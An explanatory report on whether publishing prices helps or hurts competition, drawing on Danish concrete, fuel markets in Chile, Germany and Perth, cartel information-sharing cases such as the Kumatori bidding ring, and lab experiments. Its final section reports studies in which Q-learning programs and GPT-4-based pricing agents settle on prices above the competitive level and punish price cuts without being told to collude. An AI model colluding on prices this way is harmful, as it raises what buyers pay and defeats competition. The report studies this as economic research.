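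The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of prices from 1990 to 1993, which could settle whether something other than publication helped raise prices in 1994. The recession that ended in 1993 may have led the concrete makers to discount more than usual, in which case part of the rise was a return to normal prices. In Green and Porter's model, prices also jump when a price war ends, even if nobody publishes them. But the sites' prices in Aarhus were far apart in early 1994, and one would expect them all to be low in a price war. A gradual recovery in building also does not explain why the sites ended up charging almost the same.

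The study has one rough comparison for the industry as a whole. The average value of a cubic metre of Danish concrete, counting all grades, rose much less than the prices of the two published grades. This suggests that publication contributed to the increase, because a general boom should have raised the prices of other grades too. But the average also changes when customers buy a different mix of grades, and sellers may have moved some of their discounts to concrete that the Council did not sample. If they did, contractors lost less than the published figures imply.

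Even if publication caused the rise, the sellers may have had more than one reason to stop discounting. Each may have expected its rivals to see a low price and retaliate, which would be tacit collusion. Or each may have expected its other customers to see the low price and demand it too, which would have made a large discount for one contractor expensive. This second motive requires no understanding between the sellers. Albaek and colleagues favour an explanation based on repeated dealings between rivals, but they present no evidence that the firms met or agreed on anything, and they say only that the policy "quite likely" had the opposite of its intended effect.

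### Why the sellers needed the Council

The concrete makers' trade association, Dansk Fabriksbetonforening, told Albaek and colleagues that its members did not report their sales prices to it. In a footnote, the economists suggest two reasons why the makers did not share prices this way, if they gained so much from seeing them. A member that gives secret discounts has the same motive to misreport its prices, so nobody could rely on the reports without an expensive system of checks. The Council would also probably have objected to such a scheme.

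The first reason is that the Council could remove the flaw Stigler saw in pooled information, which is that firms may lie. It took its prices from invoices, and the 1989 bill provided for fines on anyone who gave it false or misleading information. With a court order, its staff could also enter a firm's premises and copy its accounts. The drafters favoured getting information directly from firms partly because the threat of a fine made the answers more reliable. The concrete makers therefore received accurate figures about each other from the Council, at no cost and without having to trust one another.

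### Why the Council stopped

The Council last published concrete prices in April 1996, for sales made the previous November. It kept collecting figures from Unicon and 4K for a while without publishing them, then formally ended publication in December 1996. It explained that the gap between list prices and actual prices, which was the secret discount, had narrowed somewhat since January 1994, but "solely by an increase in the actual price".

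Parliament adopted a new competition law on 30 May 1997. According to Folketinget's *Forslag til Konkurrencelov* (1997), its purpose is to promote an efficient use of society's resources through effective competition, and the purpose clause no longer mentions transparency. The bill that Folketinget debated traces the reform to a committee that the government set up in June 1993, four months before the Council decided to publish concrete prices, so the concrete case was not its origin. In August 1995, the committee recommended dropping the transparency principle. The bill's main aims were to ban restrictive agreements outright and to bring Danish law closer to EU rules.

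The Council's successor, Konkurrence- og Forbrugerstyrelsen, has since accepted the economists' account. *Prissignalering og prisgennemsigtighed* (2019), its article on price signalling and price transparency, attributes the rise to the publication and concludes that the result went against the purpose of the Act. The article relies on the 1997 study for this and adds no new price data. It also groups the case with others in which firms learned more about their competitors' future prices, although the Council had published only past ones. The agency now advises public authorities, as well as companies, to watch for the harm that greater transparency can do to competition.

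## Does publishing prices usually raise them or lower them?

Prices have fallen in some markets and risen in others after governments made sellers publish them. German petrol stations and Israeli supermarkets charged less. Petrol stations in Chile charged more, as did those in Perth, Australia, some years after publication began. Publication seems to lower prices when it mostly informs buyers and to raise them when it mostly informs sellers, but the evidence comes from a handful of markets, most of them for motor fuel.

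Most of these studies improve on the Danish one by adding a comparison group. The economists measure how much prices changed where publication began, then subtract the change over the same months in places where it did not. A jump in the oil price that affects both places equally cancels out. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that prices in the two places would otherwise have moved together.

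### Chile and Germany

In 2012, the Chilean government began requiring petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and to update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. The region around the capital joined in March, and the others followed in stages until July. Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, used these stages to compare stations that had joined with stations that had not, in six cities. He estimated that publication raised margins (the retail price minus tax and the refinery's price) by about 9%.

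From July no region was left to compare with, so Luco repeated the calculation without the data from after August 2012 and got almost the same answer. Leaving out any one city gave figures between 8% and 11%. Margins rose by roughly similar amounts at all four big brands, so one company's pricing probably does not explain the result. But the six cities joined on only four dates, so there is still some chance that the result is a coincidence.

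In 2011, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that drivers knew too little about fuel prices for stations to compete properly. Since 2013, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, companies have had to report price changes "in real time" to a unit that passes them on to consumer information services. *Whom to Inform about Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2023) compares German stations with stations in France, which had kept a public database of fuel prices since 2007 and changed nothing in 2013. German petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. After five months, the effect settled between 1% and 2% for both fuels.

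These falls are large compared with sellers' margins, because most of the price of fuel is tax and crude oil. Montag, describing the research in ProMarket, said prices fell by 4 to 6 cents a litre for petrol and 2 to 4 cents for diesel, when stations and their suppliers had a margin of about 10 cents a litre.

The German prices from before September 2013 came from drivers who reported them to an app, and drivers may have reported unusual prices more often. Montag and his co-authors therefore repeated the comparison with official weekly averages for Germany and the other EU countries, and still found that German prices fell. Jürgen Doetsch, who runs a firm with 100 German forecourts, told an industry meeting that publication had not meaningfully changed average prices (Forecourt Trader, 2026). One operator would struggle to notice a lasting effect of 1% or 2% among the swings in the oil price,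 so his impression is weak evidence against the comparison.

The Chilean and German rules were nearly the same. Both made each station's current prices public, so the content of the data cannot explain why the results differed.

### How many buyers learned something new

Luco had records of where people were when they looked up prices on a smartphone app. Margins rose where few people searched and fell back where many did. Margins went up by about 12% in the poorest areas and down by about 4% in the richest, but once he took searching into account, income no longer made a clear difference. The app did not distinguish motorists from station managers checking on rivals, and people may search more because prices are high, so the link between searching and margins is a correlation.

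Most motorists had little to gain from looking up prices. Luco calculated that a driver who filled a 50-litre tank every week would save between 8 and 38 dollars a year by always choosing the cheapest station nearby, if the stations did not react. The average station earned about 27,000 dollars more in 2013.

In Germany, diesel drivers cover about twice the distance of petrol drivers, so they have more reason to compare prices, and they used the apps more. Yet petrol prices fell further. Montag and his co-authors explain this with a model based on one that Hal Varian published in 1980. Some buyers know every price and go to the cheapest seller, while the rest pick a seller at random. Let φ stand for the share of buyers who know the prices, and suppose that publication reaches a random share Δ of all buyers. It makes no difference to those who already knew, so the informed share rises by

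Δ(1 − φ).

Suppose that two sellers have no production costs and that publication reaches 30% of buyers. If 20% of buyers already knew the prices, the informed share rises by 24 points, to 44%, and the average price in the model falls from 81% to 60% of the most that buyers would pay. If 60% already knew, the informed share rises by only 12 points, to 72%, and the average price falls from 46% to 35% of that maximum. Diesel drivers are closer to the second case, since many of them already followed prices.

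This is consistent with Luco's result. The searches in his data all took place after the Chilean website opened, so they roughly measure how many motorists it reached. In both countries, prices fell most where publication gave the most buyers new information.

Getting published prices to buyers takes effort. Germany gave app developers free access to the data, and the authority listed 44 websites and apps within a year. When local radio stations began to broadcast the cheapest fuel prices, prices in their area fell further. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), the published version of the study, includes such campaigns among the conditions that help buyers. Others are having many sellers and having buyers who know little about prices before they are published.

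Buyers can benefit from published prices without reading the data themselves. *Price Transparency, Media, and Informative Advertising* (Ater and Rigbi, 2023) studies a rule that made Israeli supermarkets post their prices online. A 2019 version of the paper estimated that prices fell by 4% to 5%, mostly at the premium chains. Chains also began to charge the same price in all their shops. Shoppers seldom visited the price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data for price surveys. Discount chains quoted these surveys in their advertisements, which gave shoppers more reason to believe their claims of low prices.

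*Price Uncertainty and Market Power in Retail Gasoline* describes an Italian motorway where drivers knew nothing about the prices ahead until signs were put up listing prices at the next four stations. The paper reports that margins then fell by 20% on average.

Other findings are mixed. Luco cites two studies of fuel prices in South Korea. One found that markups rose slightly as more people had smartphones, and the other found that they fell. In Stühmeier's model, from *Price Disclosure Rules and Consumer Price Comparison*, compulsory reporting helps buyers who keep comparing prices as much as before. But it also changes how sellers set prices, which leads buyers to compare less, and average prices can rise.

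### Eight quiet years in Perth

Since January 2001, every petrol station in Perth has had to send its next-day prices to a government scheme, Fuelwatch, by 2 pm. Fuelwatch publishes them at 2:30, and each station must charge its declared price for 24 hours from 6 am. Each seller therefore sees all its rivals' prices every day. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, examined about 1.6 million of these prices and estimated that 10% to 15% of shoppers used the Fuelwatch website on any given day.

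Perth's fuel prices move in cycles. A station raises its price by about 11 cents a litre in one day, then trims it by a little over a cent a day until the next jump. For the first eight years, the jumps came on different days of the week. From April 2009, nearly all of them came on Thursdays, and from March 2010, the daily cuts settled at 2 cents. BP, the largest chain, brought this about by moving first and running small price experiments to see whether the others would follow. The average margin rose from 4.9 cents a litre to 10.

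Margins were also growing in other Australian cities. Compared with them, Perth's margin rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on which years the comparison includes.

Whether Fuelwatch caused this is uncertain, because the data begin on the day the scheme did. Norwegian fuel chains made a similar change without any price regulation. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) found that the largest chain led the others from irregular price jumps to a regular pattern with higher margins. Fuelwatch may have made coordination easier in Perth without being necessary for it. A study of Perth in 2008 would have missed the delayed change, so the other studies may have missed similar ones.

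Germany recently moved closer to Perth's system. By early 2026, its stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day, and since April a new rule has allowed them only one price rise a day, at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compares the fortnights before and after the change and finds that the rule made prices easier to search but raised average margins. The comparison covers a short period when energy costs were high. The rule also limited price rises without changing what data were published, so the study does not overturn the finding that publication lowered prices in 2013.

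### What sellers knew before

Publishing prices can help sellers coordinate only if they learn something from it. German fuel companies learned little, because the big ones already had their stations check nearby rivals' prices several times a day. Montag and his co-authors assume in their model that sellers always know every price. Danish concrete makers, by contrast, could not see each other's discounts before publication.

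| Market | Comparison | Change after publication | How sellers could learn rivals' prices before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, Denmark | None | Published prices up 19% | Hardly at all, because discounts were secret |
| Fuel, Germany | France, then other EU countries | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8%, less later | Stations checked rivals several times a day |
| Fuel, Chile | Regions that joined later | Margins up 9% | Presumably by looking at rivals' pumps |
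| Supermarkets, Israel | Several control groups | Prices down 4–5% | Presumably by visiting rivals' shops |
| Fuel, Perth | Other Australian cities | Margins up 19–64% from 2010 | No price data from before the scheme |

The results in Denmark and Germany fit the idea that the effect of publishing prices depends on what sellers already knew. This idea does less to explain why the results differed in Chile and Israel, since sellers in both countries could already learn a rival's prices by going to look, and publication mainly saved them the trip. How far the information reached buyers explains that difference better.

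The number of sellers seems to matter less. German stations with no rival within five kilometres cut their prices least, and those with more competitors cut slightly more. In Chile, the number of stations nearby made no clear difference. Perth had many stations, but four companies ran about 68% of them. Having many outlets does not protect buyers much if a few companies set the prices.

The rules in Chile, Germany and Perth all produced up-to-date data that named firms, so it is difficult to test whether such data do more harm than older or anonymous data. Prices rose in Denmark even though the published figures were about three months old, so a delay of that length is not a reliable safeguard. Austria publishes prices for only the cheaper half of its stations, which gives a station a reason to cut its price to get on the list.

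Informing buyers may also do little when sellers already coordinate. *Do Transparency Policies Work as Expected?* (Erdemli, 2025) studies a fuel market where the major brands coordinated before a transparency policy and continued to do so afterwards.

### Sellers who share prices by choice

Sellers have often arranged to share information without any government requiring it. Older examples are trade associations whose members exchanged figures on prices and quantities, such as the American sugar refiners' Sugar Institute, which David Genesove and Wallace Mullin studied in 2001. A modern example is Informed Sources, an Australian company that collected prices from the big petrol retailers every 15 or 30 minutes and shared them with all of those retailers but not with motorists.

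David Byrne has studied how petrol retailers in Melbourne used a price-sharing platform between 2007 and 2013. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Coles and BP would raise their prices first and let smaller sellers, Woolworths in particular, wait a few hours before following. The smaller sellers gained customers in those hours, which rewarded them for going along. When Woolworths waited too long, the leaders cut prices again, once to below wholesale cost for four weeks. Reaching a stable arrangement took about five years and 18 months of disorder. *Negotiating Coordination* reports that margins rose 30% as a result, and interprets the price wars along the way as messages as well as punishments. Because the platform existed throughout, this evidence does not show how margins would have changed without it.

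Australia's competition authority sued in 2014, alleging that retailers could use the Informed Sources service to propose a price rise, watch the response and quickly withdraw the proposal if the others did not follow. Coles left the platform under a settlement in December 2015 and lost access to the other members' prices. Informed Sources then collected Coles's prices by hand for the remaining members.

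Prices rose after one retailer was excluded from the platform. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, estimate that margins went up by 5.9 cents a litre at the excluded retailer and 3.4 cents at the others, or around 50%. The excluded retailer changed its prices less often and lost a third of its market share. They argue that a seller who cannot follow its rivals closely holds each price for longer, which leads all of them to charge more. Three of the researchers had worked on the case, two for the authority and one for the retailer 7-Eleven. The result shows that removing one member raised margins, but not that the original platform was harmless. Using a later model, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024), in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, add that expelling one member may not stop the others from coordinating.

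Companies can also share information with rivals through documents meant for investors. In *Naughty Firms, Noisy Disclosure*, Bourveau, She and Žaldokas studied American companies between 1994 and 2012, when many countries adopted leniency laws, which spare the first cartel member to confess. They expected companies to turn to tacit collusion as cartels became riskier. American companies must publish important contracts but can ask the stock-market regulator to keep parts of them confidential. As leniency laws spread among the countries that an industry imported from, its companies kept less of their customer contracts confidential, named more of their largest customers and talked more about products and prices in calls with investors.

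American regulators alleged that the truck-rental company U-Haul told investors on a call that it had raised its rates, encouraged its main competitor to do the same and warned that it would lower them again if the competitor did not follow. U-Haul agreed to an order barring it from doing this in future.

It is less certain whether the extra disclosure raised prices. Profit margins held up better where competitors kept less information confidential, but Bourveau and colleagues describe this only as an association. They also considered that companies might disclose more because they need to raise money.

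### A record that machines on both sides can read

In all of these markets, the buyers were people who seldom looked at the data. Suppose instead that every buyer has a software agent that reads a shared record continuously and orders from the cheapest seller, and that every seller has a program reading the same record. Any prediction here goes well beyond the evidence, but Luco's model is a good place to start. In it, petrol stations can keep prices high more easily when they notice a rival's price cut sooner, and less easily when more buyers know the prices. In an example he works through, stations learn to use the data quickly and buyers slowly, so prices first rise and then fall.

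With AI agents, buyers would start comparing prices right away, without radio reminders. But sellers would also notice discounts almost immediately. In Luco's model, as in Tirole's auction, a seller gains nothing by undercutting if rivals notice and respond at once, however well informed the buyers are.

AI agents would help the buyers they act for mainly if they could act on a low price before rival sellers matched it. A motorist can do little with a ten-minute discount on fuel, but an agent could order immediately, and an agent buying for a large company might secure a year's supply. The seller would then keep those sales whatever its rivals did next.

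Much depends on whether sellers must honour the prices they post. Overgaard and Møllgaard would ask of any information exchange, among other things, whether a firm can later retract what it disclosed and whether the disclosure commits the firm to buyers. If sellers can withdraw an offer within seconds, they can use the record to propose price rises to each other, as the Australian authority alleged in the Informed Sources case. Binding offers are better for buyers, but Perth's petrol stations had to honour their prices for a full day and still learned to coordinate. Sellers who notice a price cut within a day need very little patience to sustain an agreement. Binding offers would help more where buyers can place large orders.

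The effect would also depend on what the record replaced. If sellers' programs already collect each other's public prices but most buyers do not compare them, a shared record would resemble the German scheme and probably lower prices. If agents now negotiate private discounts, as Danish building contractors did, a record that all sellers can read would expose those discounts and make prices more likely to rise.

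## When does more information make collusion harder?

Some cartels have hidden figures from their own members. In the 1990s, makers of isostatic graphite, a material for electrodes and semiconductors, met in Italy as part of a European cartel. To find the size of the Italian market, they passed round a calculator and each company secretly entered its own sales. Everyone saw only the total, so each member could work out its own market share but nobody else's.

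Makers of copper plumbing tubes, who ran a cartel from 1988 to 2001, began sharing less information with each other partway through. At first, each producer reported its deliveries by country, and one man compiled them in a spreadsheet. From January 1998, the members sent their figures to the World Bureau of Metal Statistics, which returned only totals. Plasterboard makers used an independent consultant in the same way, and makers of low-density polyethylene used a consulting firm.

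Sugaya and Wolitzky took these cases from European Commission decisions and two surveys of cartels. The companies were already breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it can hardly explain the secrecy. If cartels need to know which member is cheating, as Stigler argued, these cartels were giving up the information they needed most. The economist Joe Harrington, who wrote one of the surveys, said their reasons were unclear to him.

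### Cartels that divide the market

Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation starts with collusion in which sellers divide up customers. Many cartels give each member its own territory or list of buyers, which the other members leave alone. In the choline chloride cartel, for instance, the European and North American companies agreed to leave each other's home markets.

Suppose the bakeries divide the town into districts. Each can supply its own district at the lowest cost, because its vans have the shortest drive, and each charges its cafés the monopoly price. A bakery hardly needs a shared record to catch a cheat, since it will notice a rival's van outside its cafés. But a bakery thinking of invading another district would like to know how business is going there and what price it has to beat. As Wolitzky told MIT News, "I can do it better if I have this information about your market."

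More information therefore affects a cartel in three ways:

- Monitoring improves, because sellers can detect deviations more easily.
- Coordination improves, because the cartel can fit its prices more closely to market conditions.
- Deviations become better aimed, because a member who wants to cheat can choose the time, place and price at which cheating pays most.

More information helps a cartel monitor its members and coordinate, but it also hurts the cartel by letting members aim their deviations better. To isolate the harm, Sugaya and Wolitzky assume conditions that remove both benefits. Each firm can tell with certainty whether another firm has entered its home market, so extra data add nothing to monitoring. Costs and demand in a firm's home market depend only on their own past, so data from elsewhere do not help the firm set its home price. All firms can see each other's costs, which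 lets them punish a cheat as harshly as possible by pricing at cost. Under a more technical condition, a signal about one price reveals nothing directly about other prices.

Their main result, Theorem 1, concerns the minimum discount factor at which the firms can stay out of each other's markets and earn the full monopoly profit. Giving the firms more precise information about each other never lowers this minimum, and raises it under two further technical conditions. The theorem doesn't cover cartels that are too impatient for the full monopoly profit and have to settle for less.

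This is consistent with Kandori's result that better public information can never hurt a cartel, because that result relies on the sellers agreeing to ignore the extra detail. The detail then doesn't help a cheat predict what the others will charge. But in a divided market, each firm sets its price according to demand in its home market, which only it observes. Demand is similar from one month to the next, so exact figures for last month help a cheat predict the price it has to undercut, and the other members can't make it ignore them.

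### A worked example

In Sugaya and Wolitzky's first example, each firm has one home market, where it produces at no cost. Selling in another firm's market costs 1 per unit. Buyers in a market take s − p units at price p, where s is 3 when demand is low and 4 when it is high. Demand in a market stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.9. Markets are paired so that one has high demand whenever the other has low demand. Half of all markets therefore always have high demand, and firms can't tell which ones from the industry total.

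A firm sets its home price after seeing last period's home demand. If demand was low, it expects s to be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1. With zero cost, the monopoly price is half of that, or 1.55. After high demand, the firm expects 3.9 and charges 1.95.

Suppose a firm wants to invade a market and knows only the industry total there. The price it must beat is equally likely to be 1.55 or 1.95. If it charges just under 1.55, it always wins, sells 3.5 − 1.55 = 1.95 units on average and makes 0.55 on each, for an average profit of about 1.07. If it charges just under 1.95, it wins only when demand was high, and its average profit is lower, at about 0.93.

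A firm that sees every rival's prices and sales can tell where demand was low and where it was high. It charges just under 1.55 where demand was low, for a profit of about 0.85, and just under 1.95 where demand was high, for about 1.85. Its profit averages about 1.35 per market, 26% more than when it sees only totals. If it sees only the rivals' prices, it can infer from each price what demand was one period earlier. That information is less current but still useful, and the firm's profit is about 1.28.

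A cheat would invade every other market at once, in a period after low demand at home, when it had least to lose. The other firms would then drop all their prices to zero for good. With ten firms, the cheat invades eight markets of the kind described, plus the market paired with its own, whose demand it can infer. Comparing its total gain with the future home profit it would lose (2.40 in a period after low demand and 3.80 after high) gives the minimum discount factors below.

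| What each firm sees besides its own sales | Gain from invading one unknown market | Minimum discount factor with ten firms |
|---|---|---|
| Industry total | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| All prices | 1.28 | 0.81 |
| All prices and sales | 1.35 | 0.82 |

Full information hurts this cartel only slightly. If a period is a month, ten ordinary firms could collude whatever information they had. Secrecy matters only when the members are close to the point where cheating becomes profitable, perhaps because large contracts come up rarely or because they expect the authorities to catch them soon.

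### When some information is better than none

Real cartels seldom meet the conditions of Theorem 1, so Sugaya and Wolitzky also analyzed cases in which information can help a cartel as well as hurt it. In one, two firms each have a home market and can no longer be sure of noticing when the other intrudes. A number from 0 to 1, ρ (rho), measures how transparent the market is. It is the chance that the home firm learns of an intrusion that won no customers, and it also determines how accurately each firm knows demand in the other's market.

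If ρ is 0, a firm knows nothing about the other market, but a failed attempt to sell there does it no harm, because the other firm doesn't notice an intruder who wins no customers. If ρ is 1, the other firm would notice every attempt, but the intruder knows when its rival will charge the high price, so it enters only when it will win customers. If ρ is between 0 and 1, a firm that cheats risks gaining nothing and still being punished.

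Let G be the profit from stealing the market when the rival charges the high price, and V the value of the cheat's own future profit if collusion continues. Let w be the highest probability that a firm can ever attach to its rival charging the high price. Cheating does not pay if

δV × [1 + ρ(1/w − 1)] ≥ G.

The expression in square brackets equals 1 when ρ is 0. It also equals 1 when ρ is 1, because w is then 1 too. It is larger in between, so a medium level of transparency makes collusion easiest. How much easier depends on how steady demand is. When ρ is 0.5, a firm's information about the other market is right three times out of four. If demand stays the same 62% of the time, a firm can become at most about 80% sure that its rival will charge the high price, and the expression is about 1.13. If demand stays the same 90% of the time, a firm can become about 95% sure, and the expression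 is only 1.03. With steady demand, even poor information eventually reveals what is happening in the other market, so the best level of transparency for the cartel is lower.

Information can also help members set their own prices. In another example, demand in both markets rises and falls together, and the two firms receive a forecast of it. A better forecast lets them charge closer to the monopoly price, but it also lets each firm see when a boom is coming, which is the best time to undercut the other. The less patient the firms are, the vaguer the forecast should be. If demand is again 3 or 4, a partly accurate forecast is best only in a narrow range of discount factors, between 0.5 and about 0.56. More patient firms do best with an exact forecast.

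Sugaya and Wolitzky found that secrecy can help a cartel even when demand and costs never change. In their example, one firm has to alternate between high and low prices, and an intermediary keeps the other firm from learning when the high prices will come. Their proof covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so it shows little more than that such a case exists.

In a later paper, *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) studied what an intermediary who can see demand should tell colluding sellers who cannot. The best policy for the sellers is to report demand exactly when it is low and, above a certain cut-off, to report only that it is high. Sellers are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high. If they know exactly how high it is, the cartel has to lower its price to stop them from undercutting. If they know only that demand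 is above the cut-off, they can charge the same price at every level above it. When demand is moderately high, this price is higher than a monopolist's. Buyers pay more at every level of demand than they would if the intermediary told the sellers everything.

The intermediary's discretion makes collusion more profitable but doesn't enable less patient sellers to collude, since the minimum discount factor for any collusion is still 1 − 1/n. If the sellers' products differ and demand is linear, though, telling them everything is best. Bertomeu, Evans and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about low demand in *Tacit Collusion and Voluntary Disclosure*, using a model without an intermediary that they developed to study the American car industry. In that model, tacitly colluding firms are more likely to share information when demand is low and when they are patient.

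### How well the theory fits the cartels

The copper tube cartel had most of the features of the 2018 model. Its members protected one another's home markets, and a "market leader" in each country set the price and watched for violations. Intruders were easy to spot because each country had its own certification label and, until at least 1995, producers could not put several countries' labels on one tube. But the switch to totals came only in 1998, when the labels may no longer have helped. The graphite cartel's Italian members listed sixteen major customers and agreed to freeze each company's share of those customers' business.

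Merck and a French company were the only makers of pharmaceutical-grade methylglucamine, an ingredient of X-ray media. They divided their customers and exchanged sales figures only now and then. Merck believed each had half the market, but its own share was around 65%. Their cartel nevertheless lasted through the 1990s, so it can't have depended on accurate knowledge of market shares.

Sugaya and Wolitzky found that three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided the market, compared with ten of the twenty others in Harrington's survey. The difference is not statistically significant, and they call the classification highly subjective.

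Members may also have agreed to report their sales only because their rivals would not see the figures. Sugaya and Wolitzky find this plausible but note that some cartels didn't have to rely on goodwill because auditors checked the members' sales. Industry totals can also help with monitoring when punishing a cheat takes all the members, because an unexpected change in the total alerts everyone at once.

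Sharing only totals hides little when there are few sellers. According to *Information exchange in cartels*, Japan's competition authority refused to let the titanium sponge industry exchange even totals, because it had only two firms and each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Several proven cartels shared little information on purpose, which weakens a common defence against price-fixing charges, that the companies shared too little to have colluded.

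### The Kumatori bidding ring

The clearest example of a cartel using secrecy against its own members comes from Kumatori, a Japanese town that awarded building contracts to the lowest sealed bid. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) reconstructs the scheme from court rulings and bidding data. The local contractors took turns winning. On a normal contract, the other members bid slightly more than the designated winner, and the gap averaged 0.93% of the reserve price, the most the town would pay.

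In August 2006, the town invited five of the contractors to bid for a public housing project with a reserve price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the usual size. It was the turn of Imakatsu Construction, whose owner ran the contractors' association. The ring took unusual precautions:

- After the town's briefing on 7 August, an employee of the association collected the project plans from the other four bidders. They got the plans back only on the day before the auction, so they could not work out what the job would cost.
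- An organiser who was not bidding told the four that they would learn their bids on the morning of the auction, instead of two days ahead as usual. He then showed each of them a slip of paper with a number above 700 million yen.
- Nobody told them Imakatsu's bid, which was 630 million. The next lowest was 705 million, and the gap came to 11.4% of the reserve price.

According to the court, the organisers set the losing bids above 700 million yen so that the others could not guess the winning bid.

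A designated loser who knows the winning bid can bid slightly less and be sure to win the contract. A loser who doesn't know it has to choose between a very low bid, which wins but earns little, and a higher one, which may lose. The town published all the bids afterwards, so the ring would discover and punish even a failed attempt.

Kawai and his co-authors modeled this with a winner that draws its bid at random. They assumed that a project costs 75% of its reserve price, which would be about 493 million yen here. The member that has just had its turn is the most tempted to cheat, because it has to wait longest for the next. In their calibration, its place in the queue is worth about 83 million yen. To deter it from cheating, the chance of winning with any given bid, multiplied by the profit from that bid, must not exceed 83 million. A bid of 630 million would bring a profit of about 137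 million, so it must have no more than about a 60% chance of winning. The ring can ensure this by having the winner draw its bid from a range between about 575 and 656 million yen.

If the losers had known the winning bid, it could have been at most about 545 million yen. The actual bid was 630 million, which fits much better with a scheme that kept the winning bid secret. The calibration suggests that this secrecy raised the value of the ring's future profits by about 56%, from 525 million yen to 820 million.

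The 56% figure depends heavily on how often large projects come up. In the model, secrecy is profitable only when the reserve price is above roughly 211 million yen. The housing project was the only contract in the data that large, but the researchers fitted a distribution in which such projects recur. The evidence that secrecy was useful, which comes from the court's account of the organisers' motives, is stronger than the evidence for how much it earned.

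The ring in Kumatori needed the designated winner's bid to stay secret before the auction and the losing bids to be published after it. Kawai and colleagues prove that if the town had published only the winning bid and the winner's name, keeping the winner's bid secret beforehand would have gained the ring nothing. A designated loser could have tried to undercut the winner and, if it failed, nobody would have known. Stigler thought that opening bids in public helps cartels because it exposes a member who wins by cheating. In Kumatori, the published losing bids also exposed anyone who cheated and lost. But hiding the losing bids also makes it harder for outsiders to find a cartel, because a winning bid far below all the others can be a sign of collusion.

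### Experiments with people

Information about rivals can also undermine collusion among sellers who never think about punishment. Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in the 1990s in laboratory markets where participants acted as companies and repeatedly chose how much to produce. When participants could see how much each rival had produced and earned, they competed harder and prices were lower. They competed less when they instead knew more about demand and costs.

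One explanation is that people copy whoever is doing best. Suppose loaves cost 2 euros to make and sell for 3 euros. A bakery that sells 1,200 loaves earns more than one that sells 1,000, so the smaller bakery copies the larger one and bakes more. When every bakery does this, the town has more bread and the price falls. Sellers who understand that others will copy them might hold back, so the effect may be weaker among experienced companies.

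Other experiments support Stigler. Masaki Aoyagi and Guillaume Fréchette had people play a repeated game in which each player saw the other's past choices only through a noisy public signal. The players earned less as the signal became noisier. Even when it was very noisy, they earned more than the theoretical maximum, so some people can cooperate with poorer monitoring than the models require.

### Which kinds of collusion a full record helps

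A full record helps sellers collude most when they compete for the same customers and cannot see each other's discounts, as with the Danish concrete makers and the two bakeries that cannot tell whether a rival's price cut or a festival has changed their sales. It helps least when a cartel has divided the market and would notice intruders anyway. The record then mostly shows each member where cheating would be most profitable, which may break up an already fragile agreement. A bidding ring gains from a record of past bids but could lose a great deal from one that disclosed the next winning bid in advance.

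The condition for detecting cheats therefore leaves out one way the age of the data matters to a cartel. Old figures can still reveal past cheating, but they help a member plan new cheating only if demand changes slowly. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example, if demand were as likely to change as to stay the same, last period's figures would not help a cheat predict this period's prices, and the members could share everything with each other without making cheating more attractive.

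## Do AI pricing agents collude, and does it depend on what they can see?

In most experiments so far, AI agents that set prices for competing sellers have charged more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to collude. Their prices depend on what they can see, but not always in the direction Stigler's argument suggests. Pairs of sellers run by language models charged less when one or both could not see the other's prices, but some simpler learning programs compete harder when they receive more information.

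Simulated markets suit this question because a researcher can hide one piece of information and keep everything else the same, which Denmark's competition authority could not do in the concrete market.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

The best-known early evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues, who let two copies of a program set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates it after every round. Here the situation was the two sellers' prices in the previous round, so each program always had its rival's latest price. The programs settled above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut too, and then both returned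 to the high price.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a later study by the same group, the programs competed in a version of Green and Porter's market, where each seller sees the market price but not how much its rival produced. Given enough time to learn, they still colluded. A low price set off a price war whether extra output or weak demand had caused it. The war was harshest at the start and then faded.

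These programs learn slowly. Calvano's group treated learning as finished only when a program's preferred prices had not changed for 100,000 rounds. Some of the high prices may have a cause other than collusion. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin showed in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) that programs can get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting too early.

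Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. In places with two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted it but not when only one did. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and when, from changes in how they set prices. German stations had to report their prices publicly throughout the period, so the study does not show what the software would have done if rivals' prices had been hard to see.

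Language models need much less practice to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on GPT-4 into the market that Calvano's group built. The agents received recent prices and their own notes, and were told to maximise long-run profit. Within 300 rounds they were charging well above the competitive price, which is the price sellers would choose if each cared only about the current round. How far above depended on small differences in the wording of the instructions. Most of the later experiments reuse this market, in which customers switch gradually to a cheaper seller. When two sellers each have a cost of $1 per unit, the competitive price is about $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92.

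### Hiding the prices from one seller

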